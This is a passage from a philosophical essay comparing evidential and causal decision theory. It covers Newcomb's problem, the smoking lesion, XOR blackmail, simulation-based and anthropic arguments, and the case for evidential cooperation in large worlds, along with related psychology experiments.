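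Philosophers remain divided over Newcomb's problem. David Bourget and David Chalmers asked professional philosophers about it in the PhilPapers Surveys of 2009 and 2020. In 2009, 31% accepted or leaned towards two boxes and 21% towards one. Nearly half gave another answer, such as that they were undecided or did not know the problem well enough. In 2020, 39% favoured two boxes and 31% favoured one. Both figures rose because a smaller share gave other answers. Among those who picked a side, the share of two-boxers fell from about 60% to about 56%.

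### The smoking lesion

In the smoking lesion case, a lesion (or, in other versions, a gene) causes both smoking and cancer, and giving up smoking would protect nobody. The better health of non-smokers is therefore a bad argument for not smoking, though it might seem as good as the argument that people should one-box because one-boxers are richer. Most philosophers, including many one-boxers, think that someone in this case who enjoys smoking should smoke. EDT seems to imply that she shouldn't.

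Some numbers will help. Suppose that half the population has the gene, and that 90% of carriers and 10% of other people crave cigarettes. Of those with the craving 80% smoke, and of those without it 20% do, whether or not they have the gene. Half of the carriers get cancer, compared with a tenth of the others. Then:

- 74% of smokers have the gene, so their chance of cancer is 0.74 × 0.5 + 0.26 × 0.1, or about 40%.
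- 26% of non-smokers have it, so their chance is 0.26 × 0.5 + 0.74 × 0.1, or about 20%.

Suppose cancer lowers utility by 100 units and the pleasure of smoking adds 1. With these percentages, the expected utility is about −39 for smoking and about −20 for abstaining, so it seems that someone who follows EDT should abstain.

In 1982 the philosopher Ellery Eells replied that besides knowing the percentages, the agent can feel the craving, or "tickle", for a cigarette. Among people with the craving, 90% have the gene, whether or not they smoke. Once she has noticed the craving, her chance of cancer is 46% (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1) whatever she does. Smoking is then worth −45 and abstaining −46, so under EDT she should smoke. The craving is already evidence that she has the gene, and smoking adds no more. In the terms used for Ruth and Helen, the craving screens off smoking from cancer.

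Ahmed defends EDT along similar lines in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. He stresses that EDT uses the agent's own degrees of belief, not the frequencies in a population. A survey may show that smokers get more cancer, but most of them smoked without thinking about genes or decision theory. A woman who knows her own desires and is considering this correlation as she decides has good reason to doubt that the survey's figures apply to her.

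### When the tickle defence fails, and when it works too well

The defence assumes that the agent can detect the craving and that the gene affects smoking only through it. Suppose instead that the gene also makes people more likely to give in to the craving without their being aware of this, so that among people with the craving, 90% of carriers smoke but only 50% of non-carriers do. Then even for a woman who has noticed her craving, smoking is further evidence that she has the gene. Her chance of cancer is about 48% if she smokes and 36% if she abstains, so under EDT she should abstain, even though smoking is still harmless.

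An evidentialist then has to say either that such cases are too strange to worry about or that abstaining is right after all. Ahmed's point about frequencies helps in many real cases, where a careful reasoner could doubt that a hidden tendency would persist after she reflects. But it can't help in a case where the tendency is stipulated to persist.

If the defence always worked, that would be just as bad for someone who wants to argue for cooperation. Newcomb's predictor presumably bases its forecast on something about the agent, such as her beliefs and desires. If she already knows these, her choice gives her no further evidence about the forecast, and under EDT she should take both boxes. Eells accepted this conclusion. Jeffrey reached it in another way in 1983 by adding a test of "ratifiability", under which an agent should choose only an act that she would still prefer supposing she had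 finally decided on it. One-boxing fails this test because, if she has decided to one-box, the million is very probably there and she would do better to take both boxes.

Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, describes both moves as ways of imitating CDT. In effect, the evidentialist holds fixed whatever produces the correlation between act and outcome, leaving only the effect of the act itself. The more thoroughly she does this, the less she disagrees with a causalist. For example, once Ruth has noticed her own temperament, she should defect under either theory.

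The defence stops working in the case of the whiteboard twins. Each copy can list everything it wants and believes without learning what it or its twin will do. The smoker's gene causes a craving that she can notice *before* she decides, but the twins share the process of deciding, and neither can observe its result in advance. So an evidentialist can smoke and also cooperate with her twin without inconsistency, provided that the link between the twins is their reasoning itself and not some trait she could have noticed first. But a causalist can then weaken the case for cooperating with anyone less similar by pointing to a trait that she could have noticed first.

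Vassend has a newer objection to EDT, which doesn't involve Newcomb's problem. He holds that an agent sometimes does best to leave things alone, because nothing she could do would help, and that EDT can't represent this. For example, a patient has an 80% chance of recovering by himself and a 50% chance if his doctor gives him either of two drugs. If the doctor thinks she is equally likely to choose any of the three options, her overall probability that he will recover is 60%. Learning that she will do nothing raises this to 80%, so doing nothing is evidence that he will recover, although it has no influence on him. The same happens whenever doing nothing is better than every other option, because the overall probability is an average over the options and the best option must be above that average.

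The doctor who follows EDT still withholds the drugs, so she makes the right choice. Vassend anticipates this answer, but he thinks a complete theory should also capture why an act is right, and that only a causalist can express the reason "it would make no difference". His argument may well show that we need causal notions to explain our choices. It is less clear that the argument gives us a reason to defect against a twin, where the two theories recommend different acts.

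### What people do

In ordinary life people do try to produce good signs. Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, asked 38 undergraduates to keep a forearm in circulating cold water, once before exercise and once after. Dean (2023), in *Self-Deception In Psychology*, reports that they could bear it for 30 or 40 seconds. Between trials, the students heard a false lecture about two types of heart, one of which supposedly went with a longer and healthier life. Half were told that people with the better heart can tolerate more cold after exercise, and half that they can tolerate less. On the second trial, the students' tolerance shifted in the direction they had been told went with the better heart, even though keeping an arm in cold water for more or less time could not change which heart they had.

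Afterwards, 29 students denied having changed their times on purpose and 9 admitted it. By Dean's account, 60% of those who denied it believed that they had the healthier heart, but only 20% of those who admitted it did. This is what one would expect from the tickle defence. Someone who realises that she left her arm in the water in order to look healthy has an explanation for the extra seconds that has nothing to do with her heart. Only a student who overlooks her motive can take them as good news. Amos Tversky made a similar point at a colloquium covered by the Stanford University News Service, where he called the denial an essential step towards inferring that one is healthy. (The figures are weak support on their own, since 20% of nine people is about two, and some of the 29 may have been telling the truth.)

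So the students were not following EDT, or at least not competently. Under EDT, an agent should use everything she knows, including her motive. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, offer a model that fits the students better. In simplified form, the total utility of keeping one's arm in the water for x seconds is

V(x) = u(x) + λ × [Σ v(θ) p(θ | x) − Σ v(θ) p(θ)].

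Here u(x) is the discomfort of the cold, θ is a trait that the person can't observe directly, such as her natural sensitivity to cold, and v(θ) is the pleasure or pain of discovering that she has it. The bracket measures how much the act improves her picture of herself, and λ is the weight she puts on this improvement. The model divides the mind into a part that chooses acts and a part that interprets them, and the second part need not have access to the first part's aims.

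Lewis's phrase "managing the news" describes these people well. It fits the evidentialist less well, because u in Jeffrey's formula measures the value of actually having the money or the healthy heart, not the pleasure of hearing about it. By her own standards, an evidentialist gains nothing from fooling herself. Lewis can't accuse her of caring only about the news, but he can still object that she chooses acts for what they indicate rather than what they cause.

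The philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, who organised the colloquium, disagreed that the students had deceived themselves. He thought they displayed a second, equally valid form of rationality, and he compared them with Calvinists of the Reformation. Calvinists believed that God had chosen the saved before they were born, so good works could not earn a place in heaven. They did good works anyway, as a sign of having been chosen. Tversky and Quattrone suggested that a Calvinist might have a stronger motive to behave well than a Catholic, because a single sin could prove to the Calvinist that he was not among the chosen, whereas a Catholic had to consider the balance of his deeds and could always go to confession.

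Quattrone and Tversky's other experiment is closer to the reformer's situation. They had 315 undergraduates each read one of two theories about which voters determine the margin of victory in an election. Only one theory allowed a student to imagine that by voting she could "induce" like-minded people to vote. Students who read that theory were more likely to say they would vote, although a single vote had the same causal effect under both. Quattrone and Tversky called this the voter's illusion. It is an illusion only if a student believes that her vote causes others to vote. An evidentialist might dispute the word "illusion", because a student's decision to vote may well be some evidence that like-minded people will vote too.

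In *Thinking through uncertainty*, Shafir and Tversky (1992) had the same people play the prisoner's dilemma under three conditions. They either did not know what the other player had done, knew that he had cooperated, or knew that he had defected.

| What the player knew | Share who cooperated |
|---|---|
| The other player had defected | 3% |
| The other player had cooperated | 16% |
| Nothing about the other's choice | 37% |

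If people weighed the two possibilities, the cooperation rate among players who didn't know the other's choice should lie between 3% and 16%. Many players defected both when they knew the other had cooperated and when they knew the other had defected, but cooperated when they didn't know. This violates decision theory's sure-thing principle, according to which someone who would make the same choice whichever way a fact turned out should also make it when she doesn't know the fact.

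EDT would also predict this pattern. Once a player knows the other's move, her own is no longer evidence about it, so she should defect. Until then, her cooperating may be evidence that he cooperates too. *Social Projection Can Solve Social Dilemmas* (2012) argues along these lines that people cooperate to the extent that they expect others to respond to the situation as they do. Shafir and Tversky think instead that people facing uncertainty often fail to think through each possibility, and they explain one-boxing in Newcomb's problem the same way. The percentages alone can't show which explanation is right or how people *should* choose, but they do make it harder to dismiss cooperating when the other's move is unknown as an idea that tempts only philosophers.

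### Selling boxes to a causalist

Oesterheld and Conitzer devised a game, the Adversarial Offer, in which a causalist makes a purchase that loses money on average. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would *not* buy. Buyer and seller both believe that her prediction has a 75% chance of being right.

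Whichever box he buys contains the $3 only if she was wrong, so it is worth 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 on average. He loses an average of 25 cents by paying a dollar for it. Under EDT, he should not buy a box.

A buyer who follows CDT instead reasons that the seller can have predicted at most one purchase, so at least one box is full. The probabilities he assigns to each box being full must then add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is a half or more. His choice can't change what is in that box, so he values it at 0.5 × $3 = $1.50 or more. He buys it, expecting to gain at least 50 cents. Once he has paid, he takes his purchase as evidence about the prediction, agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty, and wishes he had bought the other one.

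This is only a loss on average, and causalists and evidentialists disagree about how to calculate averages. So Oesterheld and Conitzer add an earlier step that makes the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer that for 20 cents she will cancel Tuesday's offer. He can't bind himself on Monday to refuse the boxes, and he knows that he will buy one. On Monday he regards that future purchase as he would regard anyone else's, so he expects to lose 25 cents by it and pays the 20 cents to prevent it. He could have kept his money by declining on both days. Philosophers call a set of offers that guarantees a loss a *Dutch book*, and many think that no rational person should be open to one.

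The seller needs to predict the buyer only slightly better than chance, which weakens the reply that nobody could predict him well enough. She can adjust the prize to suit her accuracy. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the box instead of $3. The buyer still values one of the boxes at $1.05 or more, but the box he buys is worth 0.45 × $2.10, or about 95 cents. People are often this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and had won 61% more often than it lost. A seller could predict a deterministic computer program perfectly if she had its code.

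The buyer could toss a coin to choose a box, but CDT never gives him a positive reason to do so, because he values the toss no more than the better box. The seller can also discourage him by emptying both boxes if she sees him take out a coin.

A causalist may say instead that nobody designed CDT for such cases, and that judging it by them is like testing how a car performs underwater. Oesterheld and Conitzer expect this reply to satisfy few decision theorists, because the offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to show CDT at its best.

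A further defense of accepting the Dutch book is that people who follow either theory sometimes want to bind their future selves. Before the predictor examines her, a causalist would pay to commit herself to one-boxing, because the commitment would cause the million to be there. Afterwards she takes both boxes. An evidentialist would pay for the same commitment before looking into a transparent box, but would take both once she had seen inside. The causalist changes her mind because she has lost causal control over the box's contents, and the evidentialist because she has seen them. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday. The prediction is already in the past on both days, and the buyer has learned nothing new about it. He disagrees with himself only because he treats Tuesday's purchase as evidence while it is a future act, and stops doing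 so when it becomes his present one. A causalist may think this drawback is acceptable, but it is hard to see it as a virtue of her theory.

Other replies change CDT. Requiring ratifiable choices doesn't help, because no option in the Adversarial Offer is ratifiable. If the buyer supposes that he has decided on one box, the other looks better, and if he supposes that he has decided on neither, both look like bargains. If he instead chose a whole policy on Monday and stuck to it on Tuesday, he would refuse to pay the 20 cents, but he would still lose on average if the seller made only Tuesday's offer. A policy chosen early enough can also lead to one-boxing. Suppose that someone decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, the predictor examines her on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's boxes on Saturday. If she follows the policy that she would have adopted at her first decision, she one-boxes,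 but she might not if she had never faced the decision about the peppermint, and few causalists would want her choice of boxes to depend on that.

A more promising repair drops the assumption that the buyer has exact probabilities. He might consider several probability distributions, including one on which the first box is probably empty and one on which the second is, and judge each option by the distribution that makes it look worst. Each box then looks like a loss, so he buys neither. In Newcomb's problem, the same rule still favours two-boxing, because taking both boxes is $1,000 better on every distribution. Oesterheld and Conitzer regard their offer as devastating for orthodox CDT, but list this rule among the changes that would avoid the problem.

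Someone who judges each act by its worst distribution will defect against a twin, just as she will take both boxes. She can turn down the seller's offer without accepting that her choice gives her a reason to cooperate. Elga's argument about bets on the laws of nature has a similar limit, because a causalist could respond by giving up two-boxing in only some cases. Evidentialists also have trouble with offers designed to exploit them, including a form of blackmail in which the blackmailer sends a letter only to people whose response would make it true.

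## Can a choice place the chooser in a cooperating universe?

An evidentialist who decides to cooperate may say that she has put herself in a universe where others cooperate too. This can mean very different things, some much easier to believe than others.

Taken literally, the claim that a choice places the chooser in a cooperating universe means that her choice moved her from one universe to another or rewrote the history of the one she was in. None of the main defenders of cooperation believes this. Leslie and Oesterheld deny that the choice causes anything far away. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* is a proposal for one-boxing under CDT. One commenter on it complains that CDT "does not accept that a choice can affect previous choices", but the reply is that the proposal involves no backward causation. Turchin's view in *Back to the Future* is perhaps the closest to the literal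 claim. He thinks a superintelligent AI could in effect steal a suffering person's consciousness from the place where she suffers, though the AI would be moving someone else rather than itself.

A more modest claim is that her choice reveals what sort of universe she has been in all along. Lewis could accept this as readily as an evidentialist could. Compatibilists who think that choices settle the past go further. They hold that many histories are possible as far as she knows, and that her choice fixes which one is actual.

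She may also be unsure which agent she is. If a predictor has built a working copy of her to forecast her choice, she might be that copy, and her choice would then affect the forecast by ordinary causation. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains one-boxing this way in *Dude, it's like you read my mind*.

### Better news about the same universes

Suppose that half of all possible universes are cooperating ones, because something in the conditions under which minds evolved there made them helpful. Agents cooperate 90% of the time in those universes and 10% of the time elsewhere. If we take one agent from each of 1,000 universes, we should expect roughly this:

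| | Agents who cooperate | Agents who defect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperating universes | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Other universes | 50 | 450 | 500 |

An agent who doesn't know which kind of universe she lives in starts with a credence of 50% in each. Of the 500 agents who cooperate, 450 live in cooperating universes, so when she sees herself cooperate, her credence that she lives in one rises to 90%. If she defects, it falls to 10%. Suppose she values living in a cooperating universe at 100 and the act of cooperating at −1. Under EDT, cooperating is then worth 0.9 × 100 − 1 = 89 and defecting 0.1 × 100 = 10. Under CDT, she uses 50% for both acts, so cooperating is worth 49 and defecting 50.

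No universe changes when she cooperates. Had one of the 450 defectors in the bottom row cooperated instead, the row would read 51 and 449, and there would still be 500 universes of each kind. Her credence doesn't rise on average either. With U for "this is a cooperating universe", C for cooperating and D for defecting, the rules of probability require that

P(U) = P(U | C) × P(C) + P(U | D) × P(D).

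Beforehand she was equally likely to cooperate or not, so the right-hand side is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The possible rise to 90% balances the possible fall to 10%. If she had been sure she would cooperate, she would have started at 90% and learned nothing by cooperating.

An evidentialist can accept all this, because she decides by comparing the probabilities given each act, 90% and 10%, rather than averaging over the two acts. But she can't claim that her choice increases the number of cooperating universes, only that it gives her better news about whether she is in one.

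### Choosing at will, again and again

A fixed stock causes a further problem if she is really free to choose as she likes, which is easiest to see in the smoking lesion case. Suppose that half of all people have the lesion, including nearly all smokers but hardly any non-smokers. Suppose also that a woman is born into this world over and over, and decides each time whether to smoke. She abstains in twenty lives in a row. If the correlation holds for her, she was probably born without the lesion nearly every time. But if each birth has a 50% chance of bringing the lesion, the chance of escaping it twenty times in a row is less than one in a million.

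We have to give up one of these assumptions. We could say that she will smoke in about half of her lives, but then she isn't choosing as she likes. We could let the share of births with the lesion vary with what she does, but then her choices seem to control that share, and abstaining no longer looks foolish. Or we could say that the correlation doesn't hold when someone chooses at will. This seems the most natural answer, since the correlation came from people who smoked because they felt like it.

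The cooperating universes raise the same difficulty. If half the universes are cooperating ones and she cooperates in a share c of her lives, the formula gives 0.5 = 0.9c + 0.1(1 − c), so c = 0.5. The 90% and the 10% can therefore both be right for her only if she cooperates in exactly half of her lives. If she always cooperated, still only half of her lives would be in cooperating universes, and her cooperation would be no evidence of where she was.

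Frank Arntzenius's baseball bets, which seemed to show evidentialists losing money, have a similar flaw. Suppose the gambler backs the Red Sox whenever she hears that she will win, and the Yankees whenever she hears that she will lose. Either way, the announcement is true only if the Red Sox win, which happens in one game out of ten. In the other nine, the predictor can't truthfully tell her that she will win or that she will lose. The example works only if she doesn't bet this way, which gives an evidentialist some reason to doubt how much it proves.

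Newcomb's problem doesn't have this difficulty, because the number of full boxes isn't fixed. The predictor fills as many as the forecasts require, so an agent could find the million in every practice run without contradicting any statistics. The same is true of the whiteboard twins, because the number of pairs that cooperate isn't fixed either.

The repeated births don't refute an evidentialist who abstains from smoking just once, because nobody lives more than once and a single choice is compatible with any base rate. They are better understood as a test of whether the correlation would survive if she decided for reasons of her own.

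### The termite letter

In 2015, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein published a case in which the base rate stays fixed but the correlation persists through deliberation. They called it XOR blackmail, after the logicians' term for "one or the other, but not both". In Eliezer Yudkowsky's version, from *termite dilemma*, a greedy but perfectly honest predictor writes to the owner of an apartment building that exactly one of two things is true. Either she will pay the predictor $1,000, or the building already has a terrible termite infestation that would cost $1,000,000 to control. Yudkowsky objects to the name "blackmail" because the predictor did not put the termites there.

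Suppose the predictor never errs. Under EDT, the owner should pay. If she pays, the other statement must be false, so she has no termites and loses only the $1,000. If she refuses, she has termites and loses $1 million. Introspection helped the smoker who noticed a craving, but it doesn't help her, because the correlation comes from the predictor's rule for sending letters rather than from any desire of hers.

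To see what her payment achieves, we need to include the owners who get no letter. Melas Kyriazi (2023), in *XOR Blackmail*, takes the chance of termites to be 10% and notes that the owner's policy affects whether a letter arrives. With Yudkowsky's costs, the results for 1,000 owners who would pay and 1,000 who would refuse are these:

| | Owners who would pay | Owners who would refuse |
|---|---|---|
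| Buildings with termites | 100 | 100 |
| Letters to buildings with termites | 0 | 100 |
| Letters to buildings without termites | 900 | 0 |
| Average loss per owner | $100,900 | $100,000 |

Payers with termites get no letter because both statements would be true, and refusers without termites get none because both would be false. Letters therefore go only to payers whose buildings are sound and refusers whose buildings are infested. But each group has 100 infested buildings, so paying doesn't prevent termites. The 900 payers who get letters each pay $1,000 without reducing their risk.

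The owner's decision can still be described as settling which worlds are possible. As far as she knows, there are four, since there may or may not be a letter and there may or may not be termites. Because the predictor is accurate, a payer gets a letter exactly when the building is sound, and a refuser gets one exactly when it is infested. Her decision therefore leaves two possible worlds. But whichever decision she makes, one of those worlds has termites, with a 10% chance, and the other has none, with a 90% chance.

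A small change to the story makes paying a much better policy. Suppose the predictor infests the buildings of owners he predicts will refuse to pay, leaves the others alone, and then writes to every owner. Among 1,000 payers, no building has termites and each owner loses $1,000, while among 1,000 refusers, every building has termites and each owner loses $1 million. A causalist still refuses when she opens the letter, because her building is already sound or already infested. But this time the payers' good news reflects a real difference in how many buildings have termites, just as the one-boxers' good news reflects a difference in how many boxes are full.

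The two letters suggest testing any claim that a choice selects the chooser's situation by counting how many good situations there would be under each policy. In the example with 1,000 universes, the conditions under which minds evolved fix the number of cooperating universes at 500, so cooperating is like paying the first predictor. The number would not be fixed if a universe counted as cooperating simply because agents in it reasoned much as the chooser does and ended up cooperating. There would then be fewer such universes if that reasoning led to defection. The reformer and the art lover need to be in this second kind of case, where the art lover's help depends on reasoning she shares with the reformer rather than on some ancient fact that made them both kind.

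An evidentialist could avoid the first trap by following whatever policy she would have chosen before any letter came. At that stage even EDT favours refusing, since refusers lose $900 less on average. But she has to decide which earlier standpoint counts, and in some problems there was never a time when she knew the rules but not yet the result. She also needs a principled way to decide how much of what she knows to ignore, and nobody seems to have found one that is generally acceptable.

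### Paying for a red light

In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) think the termite letter supports Lewis's charge that EDT recommends behaving like an ostrich, but they prefer a case without an exotic predictor. Kidnappers toss a fair coin. If it landed heads, they will eventually free their prisoner, John, and if tails, they will torture him. Before he learns the result, he goes through two rounds in a cell. In each round a light flashes green for heads or red for tails, and it matches the coin 90% of the time. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the device so that it shows red in any later round. The kidnappers then wipe his memory. John sees a red light, doesn't know which round it is, and is certain that he always makes the same decision when he sees red.

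If he doesn't pay, he should be 90% confident of torture. If he pays, the two lights must be either red and red, or green and red. If both are red, the second light adds no information, and the chance of torture is still 90%. If they are green and red, two honest signals conflict, and the chance is 50%. He can't tell which case he is in, so his credence in torture falls between 50% and 90% (about 87% if he gives equal weight to every possible red flash). Since he cares far more about torture than about a dollar, under EDT he pays, even though the dollar buys him only a less informative light. Under both CDT and functional decision theory, he keeps the dollar.

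The argument depends on a disputed view of what John learns. Some philosophers hold that he should learn from a red flash only that red appears in at least one of the two rounds. If so, his credence in torture is about 84% whether or not he pays, so EDT no longer favours paying. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge the difficulty, and they also offer a version with twins for readers who think that forgetting is a failure of rationality.

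### Perhaps she is the copy

John is uncertain about where he is in his own life, which philosophers call self-locating uncertainty. This kind of uncertainty gives causalists a new way to look at Newcomb's problem. If the predictor works by simulating the agent, then the simulated agent also faces two boxes, and its choice causes the predictor to fill the opaque box or leave it empty. Aaronson and others have suggested that the agent may be this simulation. FQxI's *Outside the Box* lists the computer scientist Radford Neal, who wrote about the idea in 2006, among several people who proposed it independently, and the researcher Andrew Critch made a similar suggestion in 2017.

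A predictor who wants accurate forecasts has to make the simulated and real situations look the same, so that the agent can't tell which one it is in. If a sign on the wall told the simulated agent that it was simulated, it could take one box so that the million would be put in place. The real agent could then take both boxes, and the forecast would be wrong.

Suppose that an agent gives a 50% chance to being the simulation, and that she expects both versions of herself to one-box with 99% probability. Suppose too that both versions care only about how much money the real one gets. Under CDT, she values her options like this:

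| | If she is the simulation | If she is real | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,010 | $990,000 | $995,005 |
| Take both boxes | $10 | $991,000 | $495,505 |

The $10 comes from the real agent's 1% chance of taking the extra thousand. She should take one box because her expected gain is $499,500 higher than if she takes both, even without any acausal influence. The margin is the same whatever she expects herself to do, so believing that she will two-box still gives her reason to one-box, which undermines the belief. With these prizes, one-boxing is better as long as she thinks the chance that she is a simulation is above about one in a thousand.

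But the result depends on what the simulation wants. Suppose each version wants money only for itself, and the predictor will switch off the simulation as soon as it has chosen. The simulated agent then gets nothing whatever it does. If the agent starts out 99% confident that both versions will two-box, the values are:

| | If she is the simulation | If she is real | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $0 | $10,000 | $5,000 |
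| Take both boxes | $0 | $11,000 | $5,500 |

Now she should take both boxes. Other starting probabilities would change the amounts but not their order. When a reader asked about this in *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18*, Aaronson answered that he had assumed the simulated self has no goals that differ from those of the real one. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) explains how perfect copies can want different things. Two nationalists may both believe in "my country right or wrong" and still be on opposite sides of a war. Similarly, two identical agents who each want "money for me" disagree about who should have it. Armstrong shows that the right decision in such problems depends on whether the copies are selfish or altruistic.

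This idea is particularly hard to use in defense of cooperation when the agents are selfish. The whiteboard twins are selfish by stipulation, and although neither knows which twin it is, defecting gets either one a thousand dollars more. Their uncertainty therefore gives them no causal reason to cooperate. Twins in different hats can tell which they are, though their choices may still match. Some good predictors also don't need simulations. The predictor in MacAskill's example relied only on where people came from, so it created nobody that the agent could be.

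### Turning every correlation into copies

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, ask whether a causalist with suitable beliefs about who she might be could always follow the best policy, meaning the one EDT would have favoured before the problem began. In their approach, the agent treats anything that depends on her choice as though it ran simulations of her.

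The argument begins with a predictor who is right only 75% of the time. The chooser can imagine that the predictor tosses a coin. On heads, the predictor fills the box at random. On tails, the predictor simulates her and fills the box if the simulation takes only one box. There is then one of her on heads and two on tails. Philosophers disagree about how likely she should think it is that she is the simulation. "Halfers" keep the probability of tails at 50%, which gives her a 25% chance of being the simulation. "Thirders" give equal weight to each of the three agents she might be, which makes the chance a third. Under either rule, she should take one box according to causal decision theory (CDT).

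Similar twins are a harder case than exact copies because one may not choose as the other does. Cooper and colleagues describe twins named Dorothea and Theodora. Theodora chooses twice, with her memory wiped in between, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea can choose at random with any odds she likes. She can model each of Theodora's choices as running three simulations of Dorothea and following the majority five times out of six. There are then six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so she assigns a probability of 6/7 to being a simulation, in which case cooperating could cause Theodora to cooperate. The best policy is to cooperate with a probability of about 88%, and causal decision theory permits this given her beliefs. However, it also permits her to defect for certain, or to follow the worst policy, which is to cooperate with a probability of about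 36%.

Cooper and colleagues prove that CDT permits the best policy whenever the other party's behaviour varies smoothly with the agent's policy. If that behaviour jumps suddenly, in some cases no reasonable beliefs about who one is will make CDT permit the best policy. Their results also require that the agents randomise independently each time they choose.

This is an impressive extension of CDT, but it asks the agent to believe some odd things. Theodora need not be simulating three Dorotheas in her head. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with anything that is bound to act as she does, even if it isn't a simulation. They also say explicitly that they want beliefs that would justify good policies. A causalist may reply that her beliefs about where she is should come from evidence, not from the policy she hopes to defend. One helpful difference from functional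 decision theory is that, on their proposal, the agent influences either the prediction or the final act, depending on which agent she is, whereas under functional decision theory she influences both at once.

The same uncertainty affects the termite letter. Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, points out that anyone whose behaviour a predictor simulates can't be sure she is outside the simulation, and argues that this changes what decision theories advise. If the predictor simulates every owner reading the letter before deciding whether to send it, at least one version of the owner reads it whether or not the building has termites. A halfer therefore learns nothing from the letter. She puts the chance of termites at 10% whatever she plans to do, so under EDT she refuses to pay. A thirder also considers how many versions of the owner read the letter in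 each case. About 5% of possible readers have termites if she pays, and about 18% if she refuses, so under EDT she still pays. Self-locating uncertainty can thus stop an evidentialist from paying, but only if she also sides with the halfers in an unrelated dispute.

### Making simulations and being in one

A civilisation might simulate many agents, just as a predictor might simulate one. The philosopher Preston Greene traces the current interest in this idea to a point Nick Bostrom made in 2003. Roughly, if we believe that advanced civilisations run a great many simulations of people like us, we should suspect that we are in one. An evidentialist may add that our decision to run such simulations would be evidence that others do the same.

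Suppose every civilisation that decides to run simulations creates nine simulated civilisations much like itself, and the simulated ones create none. Suppose also that if we learn we are going to run simulations, we will think 90% of original civilisations do so, and otherwise we will think 10% do. For every ten originals, there would be 81 simulated civilisations in the first case, giving us an 89% chance of being simulated, and nine in the second, giving us a 47% chance. Anyone who would prefer not to be simulated therefore seems to have a reason not to create simulations.

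Under CDT this is no reason, because the simulations we create will not be the ones we are in. Under EDT it is at least a better reason than the one for paying the first predictor, since the number of simulated civilisations really does depend on what civilisations decide. But I have no better grounds for 90% and 10% than for many other pairs of figures, and if the two were equal, there would be no reason under EDT either.

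The calculation also assumes that simulated civilisations face the same decision and that their makers switch them off before they can act on it. Otherwise, going ahead would prove that nobody was simulating us.

### Rescuing people from the past

Turchin wants to use copies to help people who are already beyond our reach, including people who died in agony long ago. Suppose someone is in unbearable pain. A benevolent superintelligence, perhaps in another part of the multiverse, creates 1,000 versions of her next moment in which the pain has stopped. The original next moment, in which the pain continues, also exists. Turchin argues that she should then expect, with about 99.9% probability, to find herself in one of the painless moments. The AI repeats this for every moment of suffering. Even one copy per step would eventually be enough, since after ten steps her chance of still being in the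 original place would be 1 in 1,024.

The AI would not know who had suffered, so it would have to do this for every possible person. Turchin therefore imagines many such AIs in different universes dividing the work at random, without communicating. He assumes that everything possible exists and that AIs that want to torture people are very rare. He also assumes that a person's next moment is any moment that remembers the present one, whatever physical process produced it.

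Readers objected to a forum version, *Curing past sufferings and preventing s-risks via indexical uncertainty*, in which the AI first copied the moment of agony. This would have multiplied the number of such moments by about 1,000. Turchin responded by having the AI create only the relieved moments that come next. But one reader objected that the original person would still have suffered. Another saw no reason to prefer the scheme to creating people with happy lives, since their resemblance to someone in the past does not help that person.

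The test for the termite letters supports these readers. The AI adds many happy moments but leaves the number of moments of agony unchanged. Turchin concedes that someone who only adds up suffering will see no difference, but replies that for the sufferer herself it will be a rescue. That depends on his view of personal identity, which he says he does not completely endorse. If being the same person requires a continuous physical or causal connection, the AI has created many happy strangers who remember her pain, and she is still in agony.

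## The argument for cooperating beyond the observable universe

Turchin's AI would add happy moments in one place and leave the agony elsewhere as it was. Supporters of evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) claim more than this for the reformer's choice. They think that if reasoners like her decide to help strangers, distant art lovers will relieve more misery than if such reasoners decide against it. Oesterheld's argument runs roughly as follows:

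1. The world is large. It contains a great many agents outside one another's causal reach.
2. Some of them make decisions in much the same way as we do, though they value different things.
3. Some of these agents care what happens in regions they can never observe, including ours, and we care what happens in theirs.
4. If we help other agents' values, that is evidence that such agents help ours.
5. Evidence of this kind is a reason for choosing, even without any causal influence.
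6. So we should act on a compromise between our values and theirs.

A causalist can reject the argument at premise 5. But for the argument to persuade an evidentialist who would cooperate with her twin, she must also accept the other premises, and some of them are easy to doubt.

Premise 2 requires agents who reason as we do but have different goals. If everyone who reasoned like the reformer also shared her goals, she would have nobody to trade with. Oesterheld replies that a decision theory tells an agent how to pursue her goals, whatever they are. Sadists playing Hofstadter's game for hours of torture instead of dollars would have the same reason to cooperate as anyone else. He adds that Eliezer Yudkowsky and the writer Brian Tomasik agree that non-causal considerations matter but have quite different values. This shows that people with different values can reason alike, but not that they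 do so as often as people with the same values.

Premise 3 rules out anyone who cares only about her own experiences, her own surroundings or the rightness of her own acts. The strangers must also be able to work out roughly what we value. Yudkowsky has warned that small errors here could be disastrous. An agent who understood everything about human values except boredom might fill its region with one excellent experience, repeated for ever. Oesterheld answers that people help one another without being able to describe even their own values in detail. That is true, but they usually belong to the same species and can ask each other what they want.

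### Who gains when nothing crosses

The reformer helps a stranger build a society that makes art. The art lover never sees or hears of this society, and she gains only in the sense that the world now contains more of what she values. The reformer gains in the same way, because there is less misery in places she will never know about. Someone who only wanted money in her own bank account could not take part, because no payment passes between the regions.

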